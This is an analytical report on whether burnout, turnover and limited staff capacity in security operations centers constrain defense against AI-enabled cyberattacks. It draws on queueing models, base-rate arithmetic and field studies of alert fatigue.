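# Burnout and turnover among cybersecurity staff as a limit on defense against AI-enabled attacks

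## What do security staff do, and why might they be the limit on defense?

Organizations protect their computer networks with software and people. The software blocks a lot of hostile activity and flags much more that might be hostile. Security staff investigate these flags, remove intruders, repair the damage and close the holes that let the intruders in. Artificial intelligence now helps both attackers and defenders, and comparisons of the two sides focus more on their tools than on the staff who run the defense. But better tools may make little difference if there are too few staff, or if they are exhausted or leave too soon.

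Many security staff work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks, investigates possible ones and starts the response. There are thousands of SOCs, and no two are organized in quite the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, an American not-for-profit research company. A large business may have several, with one coordinating the rest. A small college or local government may have none, and someone handles security alongside another job. Organizations of any size can also pay an outside firm to monitor their systems.

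In a security operations center (SOC), analysts read alerts and look for threats, engineers build and maintain the detection systems, and red teamers probe the organization's own defenses for blind spots. A manager or chief information security officer oversees them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labor and reports interviews with 25 practitioners from across these roles. Analysts often work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which tier 1 does the initial checks, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 hunts for intruders who have set off no alarm.

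### One alert, from rule to repair

An alert is an automatic notice that some activity matched a detection rule or model and may be an attack. For example, an engineer might turn on a rule that flags connections to internet addresses with a bad reputation. If a laptop on a university network connects to one of these addresses, security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from across the network, matches the connection to the rule and raises an alert. A ticketing system then adds the alert to a queue.

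A tier 1 analyst picks up the ticket and does triage, the first check of an alert, to decide whether to close it or investigate further. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this step from about fourteen months of fieldwork, during which two of the researchers joined a university SOC as analysts. For an alert like this one, the analyst looks up the outside address in several reputation services, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it at that moment. The search returns only a network address. A separate tool turns that into a hardware identifier and a machine name, and a device register turns those into a person. Each lookup needs the previous result, and the systems are not connected, so the analyst copies each value from one browser tab into the next and waits. Deciding whether the activity is a real intrusion takes only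 a small part of the time. Usually it is not, and the analyst writes a short report and closes the ticket.

If doubt remains, the alert goes to a tier 2 analyst, who looks for other signs on the same machine. In an example from *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026), a crashing PDF reader, a new user account or heavy outbound traffic might not deserve a look on its own, but all three on one system within a day may mean malware and stolen data.

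Once the evidence meets criteria the organization set in advance, someone declares an incident, and staff begin incident response, which means containing, investigating and repairing a confirmed attack. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard American guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes escalation, which brings in more people or time, from elevation, which brings in higher management. It assumes that resources are limited, advising that "because of resource limitations" teams should not handle incidents in the order they arrive.

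Incident handlers then contain the attack, for instance by disconnecting the laptop and disabling its owner's account. Acting quickly can mean losing information, because watching the intruder for a while may reveal how far the break-in extends. The organization's leaders may need to approve shutting down a critical service. System administrators help remove whatever the attacker left behind and restore the machines, and lawyers and press officers may have to deal with the people affected. Staff also pass the lessons back to the engineers who tune the rules.

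### Responders and patchers

Incident handlers may be the SOC's own staff, a contracted firm or specialists on call. Their time can limit defense separately from that of the analysts who read alerts. When NIST published the previous edition of its incident response guidance in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished with one within a day or two. In the current edition, Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. A single bad incident can therefore occupy the most experienced people for a long time while alerts keep arriving.

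Another group assesses and patches software flaws. When a supplier announces a flaw, somebody has to find out whether the organization runs the affected product and how exposed it is, then test the fix, schedule downtime, and install it. MITRE counts vulnerability management among a SOC's functions, though system administrators outside the SOC often install the fixes. Delay matters because attackers read the same announcements. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Short staffing may explain part of that figure, but Murphy and Stone also suspect that many firms do not expect to be attacked.

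### Errors, fatigue, burnout and departures

A false positive is an alert raised by harmless activity. Most alerts are false positives even when the detection rules are good, because attacks are rare compared with harmless activity. If a network has a million events in a day and ten are malicious, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events gives analysts about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalizing this problem about two decades ago and say it is still a main cause of alert fatigue. Uetz and colleagues recorded an enterprise network in which six rules in one of several detection tools produced 15,060 alerts in a week.

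A false negative is a real attack that raised no alert, or whose alert somebody closed as harmless. NIST's glossary entry *False Positive* includes harmless activity classed as malicious, and its entry *False Negative* includes malicious activity classed as harmless. An attack that matches no rule gets past analysts whether or not they are exhausted. The state of the team can affect the outcome when an attack does raise an alert, because that attack gets through only if a person or a triage tool dismisses the alert or nobody opens the ticket.

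Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts that follows from handling many, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues define it formally as a loss of decision quality, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), beyond what the site can tolerate, where Q(t) is the share of alerts that an analyst classifies correctly after t hours on shift. They also count it as fatigue when too many alerts go undecided or too many harmless ones are judged malicious. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning, because even a perfectly attentive team will leave alerts unopened if it has too few analysts. An unread queue by itself is therefore evidence of overload rather than fatigue. The habits that Ndichu and colleagues list are better evidence of fatigue. Under a steady stream of poor alerts, analysts suppress whole categories, skim by severity label or trust the tool's own score, and a capable attacker can exploit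 the resulting gaps.

Burnout lasts longer and affects more of a person's working life. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes it to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed and lists three dimensions: exhaustion, distance from or cynicism about the job, and feeling less effective at it. The organization does not class it as a medical condition. Researchers still disagree about its definition and course, as *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* notes, so two surveys that both report "burnout" may have measured different things. The review *Burnout* attributes it to features of the work rather than the worker's character, which affects the choice of remedy.

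Attrition is staff leaving a team or the profession, whether they resign or are dismissed. The attrition rate is the number of leavers per year divided by average headcount, so a team that averages twelve people and loses three in a year has a rate of 25%. Turnover intention means that staff say in a survey that they are thinking of leaving, but many of them stay.

Fatigue, burnout and attrition can each occur without the others, though writers on the subject often treat them as one problem. An analyst can stop reading carefully in the seventh hour of a shift and be fine the next morning. An incident responder who hardly ever sees a false positive can burn out from a series of long emergencies. People also leave for reasons unrelated to either. Most analysts in the SOC that Banstola and colleagues joined were students who had competed hard for the job and stayed one to two years, so the team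 has to replace most of its people every one to two years, however content they are. Each time, it loses their knowledge of local systems and users. MITRE treats turnover as normal for most SOCs and advises managers to write such knowledge down before people leave.

### Skill and the price of defense

The offense-defense balance, an idea from military studies, compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. Scholars who apply it to computer networks tend to think attacking is easier than defending, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus among them.

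Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (*International Security*, 2017) disputed the common view that cyber operations favor the attacker. In her policy brief on the article, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she concedes that if attacker and defender are both searching for flaws scattered at random through a system, the defender is less likely to find every flaw first when the system is larger and more complex. But only the defender has full access to the system, and a well-run organization can check software before using it, scan for flaws continually and keep everything up to date. Each side's costs therefore depend on how complicated its goal is and how skillfully it manages complicated technology. Slayton also argued for counting benefits, since a government that values its target highly enough will accept unfavorable costs.

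Her test case was Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel designed to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant. She estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars to cause a delay of less than three months, while Iran spent only tens of millions. She wrote that the costs on both sides were "dominated not by technology but by skilled labor", meaning people who find flaws, people who run and defend the systems, and engineers who understand centrifuges.

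Stuxnet is a single sabotage operation, which makes it weak evidence for a general claim about costs, and the political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that it is probably an outlier. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton defends the choice, arguing that influential cases deserve study, and describes her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates made in retrospect. The cost ratio will not apply to a criminal gang extorting a hospital. The observation about labor is more likely to apply, as is her claim that an offense-defense balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular goals. For example, the balance is different for a bank with a large, experienced team than for a town with one part-time administrator.

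In 2017 most of that skilled labor had to come from people. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained attackers has protected many badly defended companies, and they mention that the ransomware group Conti had vacancies too. If AI takes over much of the attackers' work, these companies will lose that protection while still having thin security staffing and slow patching. This is an economic argument, not a count of attacks, and AI can also do defensive work. But it is a reason to think defenders' labor might matter more as attackers' labor gets cheaper.

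### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The claim that staff are the limit on defense has several versions, some stronger than others, and evidence for a weaker version does little to support a stronger one.

The weak version of the claim is that fatigue and attrition make defense worse. For example, a tired analyst may dismiss an alert about a real attack, or a vacancy may leave the night shift one person short. Evidence that such things happen and do some harm is enough to support this version.

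The medium version is that fatigue and attrition cancel much of the benefit of better tools. A new detector may pick up intrusions that the old one missed, but if its alerts join a queue that already grows faster than staff can clear it, many go unread. A triage tool may save an analyst an hour, only for the analyst to spend most of that hour checking the tool's work. Supporting this version requires comparing what a tool achieves on its own with what a real team achieves using it.

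The strong version of the claim is that staff capacity sets the limit on defense. More people, or rested people who stay, would improve defense, and little else would until that changed. Supporting this claim requires ruling out other limits, such as money, old software and poor management. Slayton supports it only in part. She put skilled people at the center of the balance between offense and defense, but she also wrote that failures of defense had "largely been failures of management", and a rested, fully staffed team can still work under bad managers. Thurner and colleagues cite a dissenting study by Kokulu and colleagues that also raises management problems. Its interviewees did not see false positives as a main problem, but complained of a mismatch between managers who watched metrics and analysts who cared about usable tools.

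### Why the variable is hidden

The usual measurements leave out staff capacity. A test of an AI model's hacking ability measures whether the model broke in, and a benchmark for a defensive tool measures how well the tool sorts alerts, but neither measures whether staff can act on the results.

Uetz and colleagues tested ways of ranking alerts by risk on eight datasets and scored each by the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Their best combination averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for sorting by severity label, a large gain. But the score doesn't account for who reads the list or when. They also assumed that every alert takes an analyst equally long, though they conceded that this might oversimplify and said they knew of no accepted model for estimating triage time. Ndichu and colleagues found the same gap across the field, with only a small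 subset of the 87 core studies in their survey testing a system in a working security operations center (SOC). They recommend tracking analysts' performance shift by shift and using a standard workload questionnaire, so analysts' performance and workload can be measured.

Attackers' labor also goes unrecorded. Slayton asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's annual defense exercise how many intrusion attempts it took to achieve one success. He told her that nobody had counted, because recording attempts would have distracted the people making them. Real breaches are not much better as a source, since companies and governments often keep them quiet. The remaining evidence on defenders comes from a few field studies and a large number of surveys, many paid for by firms that sell security products.

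## How does staff capacity enter the offense-defense balance?

Most work on the offense-defense balance in computer security compares what the two sides invest. According to a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone summarize, further investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not yet fixed. When both invest heavily, it tends to help the defender, because an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws and enough effort could find them all. Murphy and Stone object that many organizations cannot or will not turn money into defense soon enough for this to hold. Staffing is an obvious case, because an organization with the budget for two more analysts must recruit and train them before they can handle any alerts.

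The defense think tank CNAS (2025) agrees with Murphy and Stone that a shortage of human time might no longer limit attackers who use AI. Each attempt that raised an alert would still take up some of a defender's working day. The calculation below shows how much this might matter, using illustrative inputs that don't describe a real team.

### A small model of a triage team

Utilization is the work that arrives divided by the work the staff can do in the same time:

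utilization = (alerts per day × minutes per alert) ÷ (analysts × productive minutes per analyst)

Suppose a team of ten analysts receives 400 alerts a day and spends 10 minutes on each. Each analyst has six hours a day for triage after meetings, handovers and breaks. The alerts require 4,000 minutes of work a day and the team has 3,600, so it can handle 360 alerts and its utilization is 1.11. The backlog grows by 40 alerts a day. After a month it is about 1,200 alerts, more than three days' work for the whole team.

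If one analyst leaves, capacity falls to 324 alerts a day and the backlog grows by 76 a day instead of 40. Losing 10% of the staff nearly doubles the growth because the growth is the small difference between two large numbers, alerts arriving and alerts handled. Small improvements also have a large effect for this reason. An eleventh analyst would cut the growth from 40 a day to 4, and saving one minute per alert would stop it.

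If the same ten analysts received 200 alerts a day, their utilization would be 0.56, and three of them could leave without a backlog forming. Whether staff capacity limits defense therefore depends on how close a team's utilization already is to 1, and the answer can differ between two organizations that use the same tools.

Backlogs don't grow forever, because analysts start closing alerts faster, ignoring low-severity ones or deleting old ones. A utilization above 1 is therefore better read as a measure of the pressure on analysts to do this than as a forecast of the queue.

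### Delay builds up before the team is full

Below 1, the team keeps up on average, but alerts can still wait a long time because they arrive irregularly and analysts cannot save up idle time. An analyst with nothing to do at nine o'clock cannot use those minutes at noon, when thirty alerts come in together. The less slack the team has, the longer it takes to clear each bunch, and the more likely another bunch is to arrive before it finishes.

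In queueing theory, if alerts arrive at random and each takes the same time to handle, the average wait is the handling time multiplied by u ÷ (2(1 − u)), where u is utilization. Ten analysts who take ten minutes per alert clear about one alert a minute, so the team can be modeled as a single analyst who takes one minute per alert.

| Utilization | Average wait before triage starts |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 minutes |
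| 0.80 | 2 minutes |
| 0.90 | 4.5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 9.5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 49.5 minutes |

Raising analyst utilization from 0.50 to 0.80 adds a minute and a half to the wait for each alert, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds forty minutes. Real waits are probably longer because alerts come in clusters, and if arrivals are twenty times as variable, waits are roughly twenty times as long. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most consequential failures to sudden surges in alerts rather than the usual background rate, and proposes forecasting surges so that managers can bring in more analysts. Attackers may also time their attacks for when defenders are short of capacity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists the freedom to choose when to strike among nine offensive advantages it collects from earlier writing.

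At least one real SOC has planned to run at a utilization very close to 1. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) worked with the US Army Research Laboratory to model its first-level alert inspection in *Two Can Play That Game*. Past data gave an arrival rate of 1,919 alerts an hour, and the nominal staffing could handle 1,920, a utilization of 0.9995. The formula then gives a long-run average of about 960 alerts waiting, or half an hour's work, even with no staff absences or interference from attackers. The laboratory considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable. To stay below that, managers in the model could call in up to ten extra analysts in any hour, within a limit of 28,800 extra inspections per two-week staffing period.

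Shah and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could overwhelm the center by sending it extra alerts. They trained a simulated attacker by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and let it observe both the backlog and the remaining reserve. The attacker failed as long as it had no more extra alerts to send than the defender had extra inspections. But the defender could call up the reserve only in blocks of 60 inspections, each equal to 15 minutes of one analyst's time. An attacker could send alerts in batches smaller than these blocks, use up the reserve with few alerts, and then overwhelm the center at will. The researchers retrained the defender's policy to withstand this attack and found no other harmful one.

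The offense-defense balance here depends on how much effort an attacker needs to produce an alert and how much analyst time the defender needs to inspect it. Each inspection in the model takes only about 15 seconds, but a script can produce alerts with almost no effort. The result comes from a simulation in which the attacker knew far more than a real one usually would, so it is better evidence about the value of a flexible reserve than about how often attackers flood a SOC with alerts.

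### What turnover takes from the team

Now suppose that two of the ten analysts leave each year. Each post stays empty for four months, and each recruit then works at half capacity for six months, which is equivalent to losing another three months of work. The two departures reduce the team's capacity by 14 analyst-months a year, or about 1.17 analyst-years, which is 12% of the total.

With turnover, the team can handle an average of 318 alerts a day over the year instead of 360, and the backlog grows by 82 a day instead of 40. Turnover can also overload a team that looks large enough on an organization chart. At 342 alerts a day, ten analysts would have a utilization of 0.95 without turnover and about 1.08 with it. To keep up with 400 alerts a day, the organization would need about 11 analysts at work at all times, which requires 13 posts. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the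 hours that experienced analysts spend training recruits.

Departures may also cause more departures, since each one raises the load on the people who stay. If each departure causes r more, two departures lead to 2r more, then 2r² more, and so on, for a total of 2 ÷ (1 − r) if r is below 1. With r at 0.25, the team loses between two and three people. With r at 0.5, it loses four people and 23% of its capacity. With r at 1 or above, the losses continue until something else stops them.

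Any particular value of r deserves little confidence. *A Survey-Based Quantitative Analysis of Stress Factors and Their Impacts* (2024) found a strong correlation between burnout and the combination of high demands and low resources at work. This fits the loop, although a correlation cannot show which came first. The link from burnout to leaving is less certain. According to *Cyber Exodus* (2026), it is unknown whether exhausted security workers and cynical ones are equally likely to leave. If they are not, overload might raise burnout scores a lot but departures only a little.

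The best-documented case of a team in staffing trouble is DFN-CERT, the incident response team for Germany's research network. Wiik, Gonzalez and Kossakowski studied it in *Limits to Effectiveness in Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (2005), using a system-dynamics model (a simulation of stocks, flows and feedback) with around 300 variables. They checked the model in interviews with the team's managers and against the few data series that existed. In 1998 the team lost many experienced people and could not replace them in time. They left mostly for better offers from industry, which a university project with limited salaries and no permanent jobs could not match. The case shows how much a wave of departures can hurt a small team, but it is not an example of overload driving people out.

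From 1999 the team also began to answer low-priority reports, mainly of port scans, in which an attacker's software tries many network connections to see which ones respond. The number of these reports grew exponentially, but the staff did not grow to match. At first people worked overtime and spent less time on each report. When they could not go any faster, they began to skip reports. Managers knew that automation would help, but the people who had to build it also answered incidents, and a victim on the telephone always seemed more urgent than a tool that might be ready next year. One attempt at automation in 2002 and 2003 took a lot of effort and produced nothing. Wiik and colleagues call this a "capability trap", a term from research on factories for when a team is too busy to make the improvements that would reduce its workload.

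Skipping reports relieves staff and so weakens the loop, but it leaves possible threats unexamined. Faster hiring relieves staff without this drawback. In the example, filling posts in two months instead of four would reduce the annual loss from 14 analyst-months to 10. Continually adding staff is harder to sustain. *Toward viable information security reporting systems*, another system-dynamics study, found that a successful reporting scheme can undermine itself because the additional reports put more pressure on the people who handle them. It concluded that continuous hiring was unsustainable and that continually improving the tools was more promising.

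### Base rates and why most alerts are false

Better tools are limited by the base-rate problem, because attacks are so rare that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculates how accurate a detector must be before its alarms are worth answering. His hypothetical site has a few dozen computers, which produce a million log records a day, and it suffers two attempted intrusions a day. He assumes that each event, harmless or not, leaves ten records, so two of the 100,000 daily events are intrusions.

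By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(intrusion given alarm) = P(I) × D ÷ [P(I) × D + (1 − P(I)) × F]

where P(I) is the share of events that are intrusions (here 0.00002), D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. That gives two genuine alarms and one false one a day, so about 66% are genuine. At one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are genuine.

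The detection rate hardly affects the share of alarms that are genuine, which depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. If the better detector catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls from 66% to 58%. Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease, since faster computers would produce more data and intrusions were unlikely to grow as quickly. Ndichu and colleagues cite a recent measurement from a single large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a true attack.

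Axelsson also assumed that the one security officer at his site, who probably has other duties, would learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were genuine, even when there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. If he was right, low utilization doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the alerts carefully.

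### AI on both sides

Suppose an AI tool cuts the time per alert by 60%, from 10 minutes to 4, while the number of alerts triples to 1,200 a day. The incoming work rises from 4,000 minutes a day to 4,800, and utilization from 1.11 to 1.33. Each analyst now handles two and a half times as many alerts as before, but the team falls further behind. With the tool, the team could keep up with 900 alerts a day, which would have been enough if alerts had only doubled to 800.

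Base rates suggest that attackers' use of AI would not triple the alerts just by increasing the number of attacks, because few alerts come from real attacks. If four of the original 400 alerts came from real attacks, with one alert each, tripling the attacks would raise the total to 408, an increase of 2%. At the rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the increase would be too small to notice. For alerts to triple, attackers would have to trigger many more alerts per attack or flood the queue on purpose, or the organization would have to buy more sensitive detectors. Detectors appear to have had a large effect at one logistics company. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, found that the large company's security tickets jumped in 2025 from around 100 to nearly 500, which they attribute to new and highly sensitive detection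 software on its machines.

More attacks would add far more work to investigation and repair than to triage. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia (2024), in *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management*, estimate that first inspecting an alert takes a few minutes, while investigating a significant one and repairing the damage takes several hours to days. If each of the four real attacks a day needs eight hours of this work, they take 32 hours in total. Tripling the attacks to twelve would raise that to 96 hours a day, more than the ten analysts have between them, but would add only 80 minutes to triage. This suggests that AI-enabled attacks could exhaust investigators and incident responders with little visible change in the alert queue.

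AI tools can help at both stages, but the gain depends on what they leave to people. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computers, applies here as well:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the original time that the tool can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an analyst spends six of the ten minutes on lookups and four judging the result and writing it up. If AI does the lookups three times faster, an alert takes 6 minutes and the speedup is 1.67. If it does them ten times faster, an alert takes 4.6 minutes and the speedup is 2.17. If the lookups take no time, four minutes remain and the speedup is 2.5. The 60% time saving in the example is therefore the most a lookup tool could deliver, and improving the tool further would not get the team past 900 alerts a day.

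The cap depends heavily on that four-minute figure, which may be too high. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues joined, judgment took only a small part of the time. If it takes one minute in ten, the cap is a tenfold speedup and the team could handle 3,600 alerts a day. But an analyst who has to repeat the tool's lookups to trust them gets little of that speedup.

If the work grows exponentially, even a very large productivity gain only delays the point at which it exceeds staff capacity. In *Chronic Workload Problems in CSIRTs* (2009), Wiik, Gonzalez and colleagues built a smaller model of low-priority reports at one long-established response team, using altered data to protect the team's identity. Two people start out handling five reports a day each and can reach at most 70 each, a fourteenfold improvement. Reports begin at one a day in 1993 and grow at 120% a year, so they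 pass the pair's maximum of 140 a day after about four years. Without the fourteenfold gain, reports would exceed the pair's capacity a little over two years earlier.

In the model, the team recovers only by automating its responses to reports. It first tries to do this with the staff who answer reports and fails, as in the earlier study. It has time to finish the tool only after it stops answering low-priority reports by hand. In an alternative run, half of the staff work only on automation from the beginning, and the team ends up handling about 80% of reports without such a collapse. Automation never reaches 100% in the main run, partly because the kinds of incident change and partly because the remaining cases are harder to automate.

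### Letting AI close alerts alone

The cap from Amdahl's law applies only while a person handles every alert. Suppose the AI tool closes 900 of the 1,200 daily alerts without human review and passes the other 300 to staff, who spend four minutes on each. Human work falls to 1,200 minutes a day, and utilization drops from 1.33 to 0.33. The team now has time to spare, and the main danger is now false negatives, the real attacks among the 900 alerts the tool closed.

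If 1% of the alerts come from real attacks, that is 12 a day. A tool that wrongly closes one in twenty of these will miss 0.6 a day, or about 220 a year. More than 99.9% of its closures would still be correct, because nearly all the alerts are harmless. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and a buyer would need to know what share of the alerts from real attacks the tool closes.

Without automatic closure, the team can open only 900 of the 1,200 alerts. If it picks them at random, it leaves an average of three of the 12 real ones unopened each day. Automatic closure misses 0.6 a day, which is much better even before counting the attacks that tired analysts dismiss. On these numbers, an overloaded team should accept a fairly imperfect tool, but a team with time to read every alert should demand a better one.

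The comparison treats errors as random, which favors the tool. Ghadermazi and colleagues cite research on adversaries who learn a SOC's priorities and choose attacks whose alerts people are unlikely to review. A tool that always closes the same kind of alert gives such an adversary a reliable way in. If people checked a random sample of the closed alerts, this approach would be riskier for the attacker, and a team at 0.33 has time to do that.

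### The 94-analyst calculation

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper from the security training organization SANS Institute, supports AI triage with a staffing calculation. It estimates that a mid-sized organization that receives 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. TandemTrace, whose platform the paper uses as its example, sponsored the work.

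The multiplication correctly gives 45,000 minutes, or 750 hours, which is 93.75 eight-hour shifts, but that is too low as a staffing estimate. If each analyst has six productive hours a shift, the organization would need 125 on duty every day. If alerts also arrive all week and each employee works 220 days a year, it would have to employ about 207. All of these staffing levels would leave utilization at almost exactly 1, where waits become very long.

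The ten-minute figure is doubtful. Few organizations would give every alert the same attention, and the Army laboratory's first-level inspections took about 15 seconds. At that speed, three analysts with six productive hours each could look at nearly all of the 4,500 alerts. The number of analysts needed therefore ranges from three to more than two hundred, depending mostly on how closely they look at each alert. The number of alerts is also uncertain. The paper's author, Mathias Fuchs, writes in the abstract that enterprises face "upwards of 3,000" a day, which by the same method gives 63 analysts. The calculation does show that most organizations could not hire enough analysts to spend ten minutes on every alert, but not that they need AI, since they could also group duplicate alerts or switch off bad rules.

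### What the simple model leaves out

The utilization formula counts all alerts equally, although most unexamined alerts are harmless. In the original example, the team leaves 40 alerts a day unread. If 1% of alerts come from real attacks and the team chooses which to read at random, it misses a real one about every two and a half days. If 0.01% do, it misses one about every 250 days. If analysts instead rank alerts sensibly and open the most suspicious first, the unread ones are even less likely to come from attacks. Many attacks also raise several alerts, so a team can miss one alert and still catch the attack. Doubling the backlog therefore does not double the risk, and for some teams the cheapest policy may be to leave the lowest-ranked alerts unread.

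Analysts also differ in expertise, and Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* that the quality of the analysis depends on the team's mix of it. Losing the only person who understands the payment system can hurt far more than a 10% cut in hours would suggest. Using the same staff better can also help a lot. In experiments with data from a real SOC, Ghadermazi and colleagues automatically removed some harmless alerts, grouped similar ones and gave each group to an analyst with suitable skills, which cut the backlog from an eight-hour shift by 60%. The experiments compared scheduling methods on recorded data, so they don't show whether analysts would work as fast as the method assumes.

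The model also treats capacity as separate from incoming work, which makes real records easy to misread. At the logistics company that Etcibasi and colleagues studied, completed tickets fell from about 33 a day in 2019 to about 15 a day in the years after April 2020, while the number of people resolving them fell only from about 120 to 103. Output per person nearly halved, but this may not indicate burnout, because the usual number of incidents also fell, from around 200 a week to around 100, leaving staff with fewer tickets to complete. Distinguishing fatigue from a lighter workload would require knowing how many hours staff spent on each ticket, and the company's timestamps show only when each ticket was opened and resolved.

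## How much work reaches security teams, and how much goes unexamined?

Security teams reportedly receive from about 100 alerts a day at a typical organization to more than 130,000 a day at one research center. Much of this difference comes from what people count as an alert, and the share that goes unexamined depends on what they count as an investigation. The vendor surveys cover far more organizations than the academic studies, but they rely on respondents' estimates.

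### What analysts call a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers, five of them in Britain. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. A lead analyst at a firm that monitors other organizations' networks said that 99% of the firm's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". In the online survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Respondents gave widely varying ratios of real threats to alerts. One reported a real threat in one of every 100 alerts, and another in 50 of every 200.

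The interviewees did not blame most of these false positives on faulty tools. They distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches its target but the activity has a legitimate explanation. As an example of benign triggers, one manager described rules that flag outdated versions of Java. The rules are always right, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so the alerts keep coming. The same manager had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, apparently a piece of furniture. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. This is closer to a false alarm, but the manager said the SOC could not switch the rule off, presumably because real attackers use the same command.

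An engineer can often fix a faulty alarm by writing a more precise rule. But to dismiss a benign trigger, an analyst needs to know what the organization is doing, and often nobody has told the SOC. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic that even the networking staff sitting next to them couldn't identify. The analysts eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool. Guessing is risky because a closed alert may never get a second look, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out.

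Earlier interviews found less concern about false positives. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers from six industries, and 15 of them said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper's introduction says that none of the interviewees considered them a major issue, but its table of answers implies that one analyst and two managers did. The most common complaint, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that the SOC could not see what was on its own network. At one university, staff expected that every student would bring at least four devices to class, and nobody could list them all.

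The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees named poor visibility as a cause of false positives, and an analyst who doesn't know what a machine is for will struggle to dismiss a benign trigger on it. Some interviewees may not have counted benign triggers as false positives. All of them adjusted their rules by hand when false positives appeared, so some may have had few left. Neither sample was random. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people and relied partly on existing contacts and referrals, while Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how analysts reason about alerts, but not of how common each view is.

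### Four years of alerts from one SOC

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues directly counted alerts at the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose network has more than 17,000 active users. Its network monitoring software raised 115.6 million alerts on the 1,329 days studied between April 2018 and July 2022. The average was about 135,000 a day up to August 2020, inflated by a wave of botnet scanning in 2018. From December 2020, with better-tuned rules, it was about 25,000 a day. By then the SOC also had a system that automatically blocked some suspicious addresses, which dealt with 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day.

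The researchers and two of the SOC's analysts then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.91% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

The last row is the measurement that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the rarity of real attacks. It counts 1,114 alerts from only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. The other two produced 13 in total, or about one in every 1.1 million of all alerts. The share of alerts that come from real attacks therefore depends heavily on how many alerts each attack triggers, so 0.01% is an unreliable estimate for another SOC.

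Much of the harmless traffic came from the defenders themselves. Outside firms working with the center to test its security set off 2.7 million alerts, 92% of which concerned a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, that became public in late 2021. Checking for this flaw produced about 17% of all alerts in the period. Another 2.6 million alerts reported failures in the logging system, not possible attacks. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the center had set up to test the blocking system.

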